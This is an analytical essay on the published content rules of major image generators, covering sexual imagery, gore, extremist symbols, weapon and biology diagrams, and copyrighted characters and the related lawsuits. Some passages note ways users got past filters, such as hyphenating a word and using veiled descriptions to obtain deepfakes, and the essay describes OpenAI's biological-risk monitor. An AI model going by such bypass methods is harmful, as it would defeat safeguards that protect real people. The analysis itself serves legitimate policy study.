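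SpaceXSI has tightened its protections for real people since the scandal over sexualised pictures of them in early 2026, but its written policy does not ban sexual images of invented adults. In its statement on the Virginia and Oregon lawsuits, the company mentioned minors and non-consenting adults but not invented adults. Virginia objects to the adult mode more broadly, describing it in its complaint as a feature "built to produce nudity".

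The August 2026 policy doesn't specify how explicit Grok's pictures may be. Elon Musk has said that Grok may allow nudity at the level of R-rated films, according to InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026). An American R rating usually means some nudity but not explicit sex. SpaceXSI's usage policy on invented adults looks much like OpenAI's, although SpaceXSI has marketed a spicy mode and OpenAI aims to block erotic pictures.

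### Art, medicine and education

Of the six companies, only Google publishes an exception that could cover sexual images made for art or teaching. Google "may make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm. It lists similar factors in its guidelines for the Gemini app. Google doesn't mention medicine, but an anatomical illustration would normally count as educational or scientific. Google decides when to apply the exception, so an illustrator can't rely on it when the filter blocks a request.

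The other companies allow medical images only where the wording of their bans doesn't cover them. Stability AI's policy doesn't prohibit a drawing that shows how to examine a breast for lumps, because the drawing doesn't show a sexual act. OpenAI's model policy shouldn't prohibit it either, because it isn't erotic. Whether Adobe prohibits it depends on what "explicit" means. Midjourney tells users to avoid nudity and makes no exception for medical images.

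Artists who work with the nude have complained most visibly to Adobe, whose Photoshop is a standard tool for them. In *Limitation of Adobe Generative AI user guidelines*, a long thread on the company's forum, Williams (2022) writes as a photographer of classic nudes whose work has appeared in museum settings. His main complaint is that the restrictions interfere when he tries to use Adobe's AI on the backgrounds of his own photographs, because there is a nude or semi-nude person in the frame. The AI's refusal to draw naked people is a lesser concern for him.

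His case is strong, even on Adobe's own terms. The guidelines tell users not to "create" explicit nudity, and extending a studio backdrop behind an existing nude doesn't create any. If the woman in the photograph agreed to it being taken, the edit doesn't obviously wrong her either. Adobe might reply that it can't tell a museum photographer from someone editing a stolen private picture, and that even a harmless edit would make Adobe a participant in whatever the user does next.

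Williams anticipates part of this objection. He proposes that Adobe verify professional artists, offer them a specialised version of the software with safeguards against misuse, and set up an advisory panel from the art and photography community. Verifying the photographer wouldn't show that the person in the picture had consented, so Adobe would also need some kind of model release, the signed permission that professional photographers already collect.

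The thread has drawn 188 replies and more than 120,000 views, though many of the replies concern other refusals. One user found that the filter rejected a prompt for a sunny day "overlooking" an alien planet but accepted it once the user hyphenated the word. Between August 2025 and April 2026, Adobe staff merged similar requests into the thread and asked one dissatisfied user for details, but their replies did not address nudity. The guidelines that Adobe updated in May 2026 still bar explicit nudity, with no exception for art.

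### Why ban pictures of people who do not exist?

Harm to the person depicted explains the rule on real adults well. It can't by itself explain a ban on invented adults, because an erotic picture of an imaginary couple shows no real person who could be harmed. Four of the six companies prohibit at least some such pictures in their published rules, and OpenAI has aimed to block them through its model policy, so there must be another reason for these restrictions.

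As Rankin summarises Virginia's lawsuit, the state argues that most major developers built their products to be unable to produce sexualised images, in order to avoid non-consensual ones. On this view, the broad ban is a safety margin, because a filter can't recognise most private individuals, and a user could generate an invented nude and then paste a classmate's face onto it with other software. The ban would also protect minors, since a system that makes no sexual images can't produce one of a minor by misjudging their age.

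This argument is reasonable, but most of the companies prohibit more than it justifies. A typed request that names nobody is unlikely to produce the face of a private person. A company that wanted only to protect real people could block sexual edits of uploaded photographs and sexual pictures of named people, and allow the rest. SpaceXSI's written rules are close to this, but such rules are hard to enforce. InternetUA reported in June 2026 that users were still getting sexualised deepfakes of famous women from Grok by using veiled descriptions instead of direct requests.

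Midjourney's rule against images of people on toilets seems to rest on offence, since the safety margin doesn't explain it. Google and Midjourney both come close to giving offence as a reason for their rules. Google wants Gemini to avoid outputs that could cause "real-world harm or offense", and Midjourney wants its platform to be "accessible and welcoming to the broadest number of users". But avoiding offence is a weak reason to refuse when an adult asks for an erotic picture in private.

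## Published rules on violence, extremist symbols and images that instruct

The offence principle also explains several providers' rules on violence, which cover gory pictures even when the people in them don't exist. It explains the rules on extremist symbols less well, since most of these depend on whether a picture promotes a cause. It doesn't explain the rules on weapon diagrams, because a plain line drawing can be dangerous without shocking anyone.

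### What counts as too violent

Francisco Goya's painting *The Third of May 1808* shows French soldiers shooting Spanish civilians at close range, with bloody corpses in the foreground. A user who asks for an oil painting of a similar scene gets different answers from different sets of rules:

| Rules | What triggers them | The execution painting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policy | Using the service for "terrorism or violence" | Allowed for adults |
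| OpenAI, 2025 model policy | Photorealistic graphic violence "in certain contexts" | Allowed |
| SpaceXSI | Critically harming human life, or promoting such harm | Allowed |
| Adobe, general guidelines | Glorifying graphic violence or gore | Allowed |
| Google, Gemini app | "Sensational, shocking, or gratuitous" violence | Probably allowed |
| Adobe, Experience Cloud | Graphic violence or gore | Barred |
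| Midjourney | Blood, mutilated bodies, pictures of a shooting | Barred |

Midjourney has the broadest definition of gore. Besides blood and "images of shooting or bombing someone", it includes cannibalism, pestilence and detached parts of human or animal bodies, so a still life of a butcher's window breaks the rule. A first-aid poster that shows where to press on a bleeding wound also breaks it, because Midjourney makes no exception for teaching. The company also asks users to avoid "visually shocking or disturbing content". These rules apply regardless of what the picture is for or what anyone might do with it, so the obvious explanation is that they are meant to prevent offence.

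Google's guidelines for Gemini cover gratuitous violence "whether real or fictional", including violence against animals. The inclusion of fiction suggests that fake evidence of atrocities isn't Google's main concern here, since people wouldn't mistake a clearly fictional scene for news. A separate guideline covers inaccurate news about ongoing violence. The execution painting is probably allowed because its blood isn't gratuitous and Google takes artistic uses into account, but a reasonable reviewer could disagree.

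Adobe's rules on gore are stricter for its marketing products than for its products in general. Its general guidelines, updated in May 2026, tell users not to "glorify graphic violence or gore", which a painting that invites pity for the victims doesn't do. The Experience Cloud guidelines, which cover the marketing products, ban "graphic violence or gore" outright. The difference is more than loose drafting, because the next item on the Experience Cloud list separately bans promoting, glorifying or threatening violence. Similarly, the general guidelines ban promoting self-harm, while the Experience Cloud guidelines ban both the subject and its promotion, so a charity that used the marketing tools for a self-harm awareness campaign could break them. Adobe may think advertisers have little use for gore, or the stricter wording may simply be older, since the Experience Cloud text dates from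 August 2024.

OpenAI's usage policy has no gore rule for adults, but it bars exposing minors to graphic violence. The 2025 model policy generally allowed violence in "artistic, creative or fictional contexts". It aimed to prevent photorealistic, graphically violent images "in certain contexts", which OpenAI didn't specify. The company admitted the boundary was hard to draw, and chose to be more permissive than it had been with DALL·E.

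The limit on photorealism fits the deception principle, because a realistic picture of bodies in a street could pass as evidence of a massacre, while an oil painting couldn't. It also fits the offence principle, because realistic gore is more disgusting. The two principles differ on a photorealistic picture of an alien tearing an astronaut apart, which would be disgusting but fool nobody. OpenAI's rule is too vague to show whether the company would refuse it.

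SpaceXSI has no gore clause either. It bars "engaging in animal cruelty", but generating a picture of a bullfight is not an act of animal cruelty.

Published rules on violence rarely include worked examples, but Meta's internal standards for its AI products, which Reuters reviewed in August 2025, do. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the document ran to more than 200 pages, and Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. If a user asked for "man disemboweling a woman", the system could show a man threatening a woman with a chainsaw, but not attacking her with it. For "kids fighting", a boy punching a girl in the face was acceptable, but a realistic picture of one small girl impaling another was not. Pictures of someone hurting an old man could not show death or gore.

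Meta based its rule on how severe an injury the picture shows, not on the user's intent or how frightening the picture is. The user who asked for a disembowelling wanted the same thing whichever picture came back, and the chainsaw threat is arguably more frightening than many wounds. The examples also don't distinguish between pictures that glorify violence and pictures that serve a story. This makes the rule easy for staff to apply, but it would treat a war memorial and a torture fantasy alike if both showed the same wound.

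Evelyn Douek, who studies speech regulation at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that producing troubling material differs from letting users post it. She was commenting on other parts of the document, but the distinction also matters for gore. Image generators have some reason to be stricter than social networks, because removing a real photograph of a massacre may hide evidence of a crime, while refusing to generate a fake one does not. Strict rules may still block the teacher's request for a first-aid poster.

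### Rules on hateful symbols

OpenAI has published the most specific rule on extremist symbols. Its 2025 model policy let users generate hateful symbols "in a critical, educational, or otherwise neutral context", as long as the images didn't clearly praise or endorse extremist agendas. It also aimed to block extremist propaganda and recruitment material. Joanne Jang publicly defended the decision to allow hateful symbols in these contexts.

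In the rule, "neutral" means that users don't need a good reason for wanting the symbol, and "clearly" means that doubtful cases are decided in the user's favour. OpenAI resolved doubts about age in uploaded photographs against the user, which is defensible because wrongly allowing an ambiguous swastika does much less damage than wrongly allowing someone to edit a child's photograph.

It is unclear whether the rule still applies in this form. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 don't restate it, although the Images 2.5 card lists hate and extremism as separate test categories. OpenAI's usage policy bars harassment and "hate-based violence" but has no general ban on hateful content. An admiring portrait of a Nazi officer might therefore break the model policy without breaking any rule that users agree to.

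Other providers regulate the message and don't mention symbols. Adobe bars content that "attacks or dehumanizes a group", and separately bars promoting terrorism or violent extremism. Google bars content that facilitates hate speech or violent extremism, and its guidelines for Gemini give examples such as malicious comparisons of protected groups to animals. Midjourney bars images that people can view as racist, homophobic or derogatory to a community, so whether an image breaks the rule depends on its audience. SpaceXSI has no rule on hateful content, only one against "pro-terrorist activities".

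Providers have good reasons not to publish a list of banned symbols. Verfassungsschutz's *Right-wing extremism* (2022), a brochure from Germany's domestic intelligence service, notes that the historical Nazis did not create all the signs that right-wing extremists use. Neo-Nazis use the number 88, for example, as a code for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. A filter that blocked the number would also block an 88th birthday card, and extremists would soon switch to another code.

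### The German ban

German law has the opposite default to OpenAI's. Section 86a of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to distribute or publicly use the symbols of unconstitutional and terrorist organisations, including flags, uniforms, slogans and greetings. The section doesn't list individual symbols either, but it covers the swastika, the SS runes and the Hitler salute. *Concept and significance of National Socialist symbols*, an explainer from the law firm MTR Legal, notes that the ban extends to digital content.

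The ban has wide exceptions. According to the legal text reproduced by bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, the Criminal Code exempts civic education, efforts to resist unconstitutional movements, art, science, research, teaching, reporting on current or historical events, and "similar purposes". But MTR Legal warns that even these uses often need careful legal analysis.

Recorded propaganda offences in Germany rose from 8,337 in 2004 to 10,881 in 2005, according to Stegbauer's *The Ban of Right-Wing Extremist Symbols According to Section 86a*.

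The German exceptions and OpenAI's rule lead to the same result in most cases, since both allow teaching and criticism. They differ when a picture has no evident purpose. OpenAI's 2025 rule seems to allow a request for a plain swastika on a white background as neutral, but displaying that picture on a shop window in Munich is probably a crime, because the display has no purpose such as art or teaching.

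The German offence mostly concerns the public use of a symbol, so a user who generates a swastika and leaves it in a private chat has probably not committed it. But companies can apply the law through their own general rules, which can prohibit a Nazi poster in Berlin without mentioning Nazis. SpaceXSI bars attempts to generate or distribute content that is illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction", and Google and Adobe bar uses that violate applicable law.

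### Four swastikas

The same symbol can appear in a history textbook, on a Hindu temple, on a film poster or on a recruitment flyer. The textbook case is fairly easy to judge. A labelled diagram of Nazi Germany's flag is educational under OpenAI's 2025 rule, and German law exempts teaching. The diagram shouldn't break Google's rules because it doesn't facilitate hatred, and Google also "may make exceptions" for education. Adobe's rule doesn't apply because the diagram attacks no group. Only Midjourney's rules leave real doubt, since some people might find the flag disturbing and the company has no exception for schools.

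On a temple, the swastika is a religious symbol. Hindus, Buddhists and Jains have used it this way for far longer than Nazism has existed, so a travel magazine that wants a picture of a temple doorway shouldn't need an exception to a rule against hateful symbols. But a filter that detects only the shape would block the temple along with the Nazi flag. A company that accepted this error to avoid upsetting viewers would probably upset Hindus by treating a sacred symbol as hate speech.

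The film poster is harder to judge. Suppose it shows an SS officer from below, in front of a wall of red banners. He is the film's villain, but Nazi propaganda used the same camera angle and banners, and the company's filter checks the poster without the context of the film. OpenAI's rule probably allows the poster because it doesn't clearly endorse anything. Germany's exception for art protects a film more securely than its advertising. Universal kept swastikas out of its German publicity for *Inglourious Basterds* in 2009, although the film itself could show them. If the officer is shooting someone, Midjourney bars the poster as gore, regardless of any Nazi symbols.

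The flyer puts the swastika above a slogan and the time of a meeting. It breaks OpenAI's model policy both by endorsing an extremist group and by trying to recruit for it. Adobe, Google and Midjourney presumably bar it too, and no exception in German law covers it. SpaceXSI is the outlier, because a neo-Nazi group that stays within American law and doesn't call for violence isn't obviously engaged in "pro-terrorist activities". An organiser in Texas may therefore be able to make the flyer without breaking the company's policy, though the same flyer would break it in Berlin.

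How offensive an image is doesn't predict well whether providers will refuse it. A flyer with a small swastika in the corner is less shocking than the film poster, but most providers have a clearer reason to refuse the flyer because it could win supporters for a movement that threatens other people.

None of the six candidate principles captures this exactly. Real-world uplift comes closest, since the flyer is a tool for the recruiter, but the uplift is small because anyone can put a swastika on a flyer with ordinary software. A determined recruiter could also ask for the textbook flag and add the slogan afterwards. Companies may not want to make propaganda for Nazis, even when refusing prevents very little. That reason is moral, but it concerns the company's own conduct more than the consequences. Legal exposure is a plausible reason in Germany and a weaker one in the United States, where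 the constitution protects most such flyers.

### Images that instruct

A weapon diagram can give practical help to someone trying to make a weapon. When OpenAI released its new image generator in March 2025, it named "schematics and instructions for making weapons" among the risks. Earlier generators could draw a convincing gun, but the new model could also produce a labelled diagram because it could follow detailed instructions and reliably put text into an image. OpenAI aimed to block images that gave advice on weapons, violent wrongdoing or other crimes such as theft. It described this as similar to its approach with other models, which makes sense because instructions for making explosives are no safer in an image than in text.

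Providers differ on which weapons they name. OpenAI's usage policy bars the development, procurement or use of any weapon, including conventional ones. The Gemini guidelines rule out "guides for building weapons" and instructions for suicide and other self-harm. SpaceXSI names only biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction, so it has no specific rule against plans for a home-made pistol, although its bans on promoting critical harm and on illegal content might cover them. Adobe and Midjourney don't mention weapon instructions and would have to rely on general rules about harm or illegality.

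Strictly, uplift depends on what the user could have done anyway. A redrawn page from a published army manual gives a would-be gunsmith very little, whereas a diagram of the step beginners get wrong could help him a lot. The published weapons rules don't depend on this comparison, and OpenAI bars help with weapons development whether or not the same drawing is in a public library. The rules are therefore broader than the principle behind them, which may be sensible, since checking what is already available would be slow and a filter couldn't do it reliably.

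### OpenAI's biological-risk policy

OpenAI tries to measure how much its models could help someone make biological weapons. Its Preparedness Framework, a system for tracking severe risks, has a "High" threshold for biology. Roughly, a model reaches that threshold if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat.

In the April 2026 tests, OpenAI wrote prompts to elicit images that could help someone make dangerous substances such as biotoxins, and an expert found a few of the resulting infographics accurate enough to help a novice. In response, OpenAI decided to protect Images 2.0 as if the model had High capability in biology. It wrote a version of its biological-risk policy for images and built a set of 772 images to test the monitor that enforces it.

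OpenAI used a different test for Images 2.5 in September. Each image model had to answer biology questions designed for language models by writing its reasoning and final answer inside a picture, and OpenAI graded only the final answer. Neither of the two Images 2.5 models crossed the High threshold, but OpenAI kept the biological policy for every input and output, calling this "a precautionary approach".

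One good reason to keep a safeguard that the test results didn't require is that the September test mostly measured the models' own knowledge, and a user can supply missing knowledge. Someone might upload a dense page from a laboratory protocol and ask for a clear poster with numbered steps. The model could make the poster without much knowledge of biology, and clear steps may be what a novice lacks. Images 2.0 could also search the web in its "thinking" mode, so it might draw accurate instructions using information it found there. OpenAI doesn't make this argument in either system card, but it would explain why the company checks uploads as well as finished images.

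Wrongly blocking an image also does much less harm than missing a dangerous one. If the monitor blocks a diagram of a virus, a student has to find another, but if it misses a usable guide to producing a toxin, people could die. This argument holds even when dangerous images are unlikely, provided that the monitor doesn't block too many harmless ones.

OpenAI reports that the monitor's recall (the share of dangerous images it catches) and precision (the share of blocked images that are dangerous) are comparable to those of its text systems, but it gives no figures, so it is hard to judge how many harmless images the monitor blocks. Users now make 4 billion images a week with the company's products, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), so even with a low error rate the monitor could block many harmless images, such as diagrams for biology homework.

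OpenAI had taken a similar precaution with text. Its system card *ChatGPT agent* treated the product, which could browse the web and run code, as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level.

Besides blocking images, OpenAI feeds the monitor's findings into a wider search for biological misuse. AI models and human reviewers look for continuing patterns, and OpenAI suspends some accounts. This makes sense because a user could split a dangerous project into separate requests. Drawings of a fermenter and a drying process might each look like ordinary industrial biology, while the sequence of requests suggests misuse.

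This policy is much better evidence for the uplift principle than a generic ban on weapons. It requires OpenAI to run an extra check on ordinary requests and risk annoying legitimate users. A diagram of laboratory glassware doesn't wrong a depicted person, deceive viewers or disgust them, so the other moral explanations don't apply. Legal and commercial risk might explain the policy, since a company that had helped someone make a toxin would face lawsuits and worse. But OpenAI kept the safeguard after its own tests could have justified dropping it, which suggests that the worry about misuse was at least partly sincere.

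### Depicting an act and teaching it

A picture can depict a crime without teaching anyone how to commit it. A still from a thriller might show a man joining wires to an alarm clock. Viewers can tell that he is building a bomb, but they can't learn how to build one from the picture. A circuit diagram with the right components labelled could teach them, although it shows no violence.

Midjourney's detailed rules mostly cover what an image shows. They bar a painting of a firing squad but don't specifically address a diagram for making the rifles. OpenAI's usage policy bars help with making weapons but has no rule against an adult generating a bloody painting. OpenAI's emphasis is better for preventing violence, while Midjourney's makes more sense for a company that wants people to be able to browse one another's pictures without seeing severed limbs.

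An exception for education is much easier to justify for symbols and gore than for images that instruct. A teacher who shows a swastika in class is explaining Nazism, not advocating it, but a nerve-agent recipe is just as usable when it appears in a lesson. Google's exceptions for education and art, which it announced in *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, aren't limited to particular prohibitions.

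The amount of detail matters most in pictures that both depict and teach. A museum might want a cutaway drawing of a wartime submachine gun to show visitors how the bolt moves. That drawing would give little help to someone who wants to make the gun. Adding exact dimensions, materials and the order of assembly would turn it into a guide to building one, even if the museum still wanted it for the same display.

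## Rules and lawsuits on copyrighted characters and artists' styles

A picture of Darth Vader watering roses shows no real person, wouldn't mislead anyone and contains no dangerous information. If a provider refuses to make it, the refusal protects Disney, which owns the character. Either the property principle or fear of a lawsuit could explain the refusal, and the two are hard to separate because a property right usually comes with a right to sue.

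### What the policies leave to the user

Nearly every provider forbids users to infringe other people's intellectual property but leaves them to work out what counts as infringement. Unlike blood, infringement can't be identified just by looking at a picture, because it depends on who owns the character, whether the owner gave permission and what the user does with the picture. For example, a fan might put an image of Darth Vader on a friend's birthday card, and a company might print the same image on ten thousand mugs.

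American law also allows some copying without permission as "fair use", a defence that depends on matters such as the purpose of the copying and the harm to the owner's market. Parody often qualifies. The clauses therefore ban only unlawful pictures of Darth Vader. Users would need a lawyer's advice to know which pictures are unlawful, and even a lawyer might not be sure.

Midjourney's terms of service require users to respect other people's rights. But in its answer to a lawsuit by Disney and Universal, Midjourney (2025) argued that it "cannot know whether any particular image is infringing" unless the copyright owner complains and the company learns how the image is used. If that is true, users probably can't judge infringement much better, although they do know how they plan to use the image.

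The written clauses are thus a poor guide to what a system will draw. Filters, licensing deals and court papers are more informative.

### Characters and styles in copyright law

Copyright protects a particular expression, such as a drawing or film, but not the idea or technique behind it. A character counts as expression if it is distinctive enough. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) summarises a ruling in Hollywood studios' suit against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Hailuo AI video generator. The court held that protection extends to "sufficiently distinctive" elements within a work, and that the studios had identified dozens of characters that met this standard. A new picture of Buzz Lightyear can therefore infringe even if no film contains that pose or background.

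Copyright doesn't protect a style the way it protects a character. Anyone may paint the soft skies and lush meadows typical of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio. But Totoro, the forest spirit in one of its films, is a character, so adding him to the painting may infringe copyright. The distinction is less clear when a style is closely tied to a few works, since a good imitation may copy parts of them.

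A character's legal protection also depends on its age. The Mickey Mouse of the 1928 cartoon *Steamboat Willie* entered the American public domain in 2024, while Disney still holds the copyright in later versions. A company that cared only about property rights would let users draw the early Mickey, but a filter that blocks the name "Mickey Mouse" blocks the early version too.

### Characters that nobody named

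A filter on names also misses characters that users get without naming them. The best-known demonstration is *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem*, a January 2024 article by the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen. They gave version 6 of Midjourney short prompts that named no character, and Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) reproduces several of the results:

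| Words in the prompt | Characters in the picture |
|---|---|
| "yellow 3d cartoon character with goggles and overalls" | Minions |
| "popular 90's animated cartoon with yellow skin" | The Simpsons |
| "animated toys" | *Toy Story* characters |
| "protocol droid from classic sci-fi movie" | C-3PO and R2-D2 |
| "screencap" | Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa |

This happens because of how the models are trained. Midjourney says its models learn statistical relationships between words and visual features from billions of images paired with text. If most of the training images captioned as something yellow with goggles and overalls show Minions, a prompt with those words will most likely produce a Minion. The model can do this without looking up a stored image, and this training doesn't teach it to avoid the character.

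Some of the prompts are more damning than others. Georgetown Law points out in an analysis of the case that some are fairly specific, such as "black armor with light sword", which produced Darth Vader. A user who types that probably wants Vader or something close to him. Someone who types "animated toys" might want a wooden train and a teddy bear, but could get Disney's property without intending to. The "screencap" prompt asks for a still from an existing film or show without specifying one.

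Marcus and Southen chose prompts to expose the problem, so their examples can't show how often it occurs in ordinary use. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), Luxi He, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues studied it more systematically, using a set of popular characters from different studios and regions. They found that two generic keywords were sometimes enough to generate one of these characters; "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario.

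Luxi He and colleagues also tested defences, scoring them on whether the protected character disappeared and whether the picture still matched what the user wanted. The second score matters because a system could avoid infringement by returning unrelated pictures, which would make it useless. Rewriting the prompt before it reaches the model, as OpenAI did with DALL·E, was not enough unless combined with methods such as negative prompts, which specify what the model should leave out.

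The measurements in both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since Midjourney has reached version 8 and OpenAI has replaced DALL·E. The mechanism the studies revealed is still a reason to check the finished image as well as the prompt.

### OpenAI's rule on living artists

In March 2025, OpenAI made its image model refuse requests for images in the style of a living artist. OpenAI called this a "conservative approach" and said the model's ability to imitate artists by name had raised concerns in the creative community. Within days, users were turning family photographs and internet memes into scenes in the style of Studio Ghibli films. OpenAI allowed this, saying that it blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted broader studio styles.

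The property principle doesn't justify treating a living artist's style differently from a studio's. Copyright protects neither, and if OpenAI wanted to give creators more protection than the law does, a studio would have as good a claim to it as an illustrator. The principle also doesn't explain why OpenAI's refusal covers only living artists. It doesn't cover Pablo Picasso, who died in 1973, even though his heirs still hold the copyright in many of his paintings.

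Harm to the artist is a better reason for treating living and dead artists differently. An illustrator who lives on commissions may lose some of them if anybody can generate an imitation in seconds, which can't happen to a dead painter. This reason resembles the depicted-person principle, except that the person at risk is the one whose work the model imitates, not the one in the picture. But it doesn't fit the exception for studios very well. Hayao Miyazaki, who co-founded Studio Ghibli and directed many of its best-known films, is alive. Taken literally, OpenAI's rule blocks prompts that name him but allows prompts that name his studio, although both would probably produce much the same image. Studios also employ many less famous living artists, whose work makes up the studio's style.

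The rule makes more sense if the objection is to using a person's name as a command. OpenAI described the problem as arising when an artist's "name is used in the prompt". In 2022, the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter, became popular in prompts for Stable Diffusion, and he worried that imitations would bury his own work in search results. An artist in his position has a complaint even if nobody has copied any of their paintings. Seeing a studio's name in thousands of prompts is presumably less personal, because the name is a brand.

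The rule also suited OpenAI commercially. Individual artists had been among the loudest critics of image generators, and few users would miss any one illustrator's style, while Ghibli pictures were bringing OpenAI enormous attention. Convenience probably explains at least the part of the rule that covers studios.

Studio styles seem to have remained available. In Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*, a reporter who previewed the April 2026 model asked for a tortoiseshell cat in the pixel-art style of the third generation of Pokémon games and got a convincing one. This fits the 2025 line, since the image used the games' look but none of their characters.

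### Adobe's stricter rules for pictures on sale

Adobe applies much tighter rules to images submitted to Adobe Stock, its marketplace for licensed images. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, updated in June 2026, bars contributors from using the names of artists, known real people, fictional characters or creative works in prompts, titles or keywords. The ban extends to phrases such as "in the style of", "inspired by" and "in the tradition of". The policy's examples include Banksy, Yayoi Kusama, Pikachu and Gandalf.

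The rule has no exception for dead artists, even those whose work has long been out of copyright, so a contributor who prompts for a harbour "in the style of" Rembrandt breaks it. It also restricts the wording of prompts more than the images they produce. Someone who asks for a pumpkin covered in rows of black dots, without mentioning Kusama, seems to comply with this particular rule while getting something very like her work.

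Adobe is stricter with AI images than with ordinary photographs and illustrations. A photograph or illustration that refers to a character may qualify as "illustrative editorial" content, which customers can use to accompany an article but not to advertise a product. AI-generated images don't qualify, so a contributor can submit a photograph of a Spider-Man balloon at a street parade but not an AI-generated picture of the same balloon.

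These rules go well beyond the property principle, which gives no reason to protect Rembrandt. Legal and commercial risk explains them more easily. Adobe sells these images to businesses that want to use them in advertisements without worrying about lawsuits, and a keyword such as "Pikachu" could be used as evidence against it if Nintendo complained. Adobe also loses little by refusing a submission, because the marketplace has many similar pictures. Its general guidelines for people who generate images for themselves are looser. They warn against prompts designed to produce infringing content, which leaves room for innocent uses of a painter's name.

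### The lawsuits

No American court has yet decided whether an image generator may draw other people's characters on request. Three suits bear on the question most directly:

| Suit | Filed | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. against Midjourney | June and September 2025 | No ruling on fair use |
| The same studios against MiniMax | September 2025 | Court has refused to dismiss the case |
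| Sarah Andersen and other artists against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway | January 2023 | Hearing scheduled for 17 February 2027 |

The artists' suit is the oldest copyright case against generative AI companies, and it has moved slowly. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen’s copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026) reports that the next hearing, on whether the judge can decide the case without a trial, was postponed from November 2026 at Andersen's request.

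In their lawsuit against Midjourney, Disney and Universal call the service a "virtual vending machine" for copies of their characters. They accuse the company of direct infringement, for making and displaying the copies itself, and of secondary infringement, for what its users do. Before suing, they asked Midjourney to reject prompts for their characters or to screen the finished images. They point out that Midjourney already has technical measures against violence and nudity, and that other AI services have copyright protections.

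Midjourney admits that its moderation limits violence and nudity. Its rules bar pictures of a butcher's window or a person on a toilet, which may harm nobody, yet the studios suing it could get Darth Vader by typing his name. This doesn't prove infringement, but it shows that Midjourney chose what to block much more to avoid offence than to protect copyright.

Warner Bros. alleges that Midjourney at first blocked users from making videos out of many infringing images, then lifted the block in August 2025 (Claims Journal, 2025). IPWatchdog's *Warner Bros. Complaint Alleges Midjourney’s Copyright Infringement is ‘Systematic’ and ‘Willful’* (2025) adds that Midjourney advertised the change as an improvement that would mean "fewer blocked jobs". If that is accurate, Midjourney had a working filter and decided that it refused too many requests. The reason may be more innocent, since a filter that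 blocks Batman may also block other men in dark capes, and reducing over-refusal is a legitimate aim. The court hasn't ruled on the allegation.

### Midjourney's defence

Midjourney argues that training on copyrighted pictures is fair use because the model extracts statistical information from them and uses it to make something new. It cites two June 2025 rulings, in cases against Meta and Anthropic, in which judges called training AI models "highly transformative" and "spectacularly" transformative. Both cases were about books and language models. The plaintiffs in the Anthropic case didn't allege that the system gave users infringing copies of their books, so that ruling is of limited help to Midjourney, whose users can download pictures of Yoda.

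Midjourney describes its service as a tool that users direct, and lists lawful reasons for drawing a famous character, such as non-commercial fan art, trying out ideas and social criticism. It also notes that many dozens of its subscribers have accounts linked to the studios' corporate email addresses. In Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, the attorney Randall McCarthy says that a generated image may be only a draft, and that nobody is guilty of infringement "before you're done painting".

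These arguments have some force. A blanket block on Darth Vader would stop a cartoonist from drawing a politician as Vader, a common and often lawful kind of satire. The filter can't detect how the picture is used afterwards, just as Google can't see the caption under a fake photograph. But McCarthy's comparison leaves out the company's role. A painter who sketches Vader at home sells nothing until the work is finished, while Midjourney charges for a subscription and delivers a complete picture.

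Midjourney's proposed remedy is also weaker than it sounds. It wants copyright owners to request takedowns by sending the web address of each infringing image. This suits a website where a pirated film stays at one address, but if Disney had one picture of Elsa removed from Midjourney, a subscriber could generate another a minute later.

### What the Cox ruling changed

In March 2026, the US Supreme Court made secondary claims harder to win in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a case about an internet provider whose customers pirated music. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that the court held that contributory liability, the kind of secondary liability at issue, requires intent. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the company actively induced infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful uses. Image generators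 have many lawful uses, so the argument about them is mostly over inducement.

Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) notes that knowing about infringement and failing to take stronger action is no longer enough for secondary liability. This weakens one legal reason for filtering characters. A company that ignores a studio's letters and adds no filter is now safer from a secondary liability claim, though it can still lose on direct infringement.

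Midjourney asked the judge in July to reject the contributory claim on this basis. It argued that the studios hadn't alleged the affirmative encouragement that inducement requires, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied in August that *Cox* doesn't protect companies that intentionally promote infringement. The motion was still pending in mid-October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026), and the chronology in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Disney v. Midjourney* lists no ruling since.

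In the MiniMax case, the court let the studios' inducement claim proceed, although they still have to prove it. The court found it was enough that MiniMax had advertised Hailuo AI as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket", put the studios' superheroes in its advertisements and paid Instagram users to promote it with more of those characters.

The studios' evidence against Midjourney is less direct. They rely partly on its Explore page, where anyone could search for "Yoda" or "Shrek" and find pictures that subscribers had made, along with the prompts. They argue that this gallery advertises the service's ability to copy their characters. Midjourney can answer that a searchable gallery of users' work is not an advertisement for infringement, and it has objected that the original complaint gave no examples of the alleged marketing. Arnold & Porter expects copyright owners to look for signs of encouragement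 in product design, marketing and internal communications. Removing a filter and promising "fewer blocked jobs" may count as such a sign, depending on what the company's staff wrote to one another at the time.

### What the court papers may reveal

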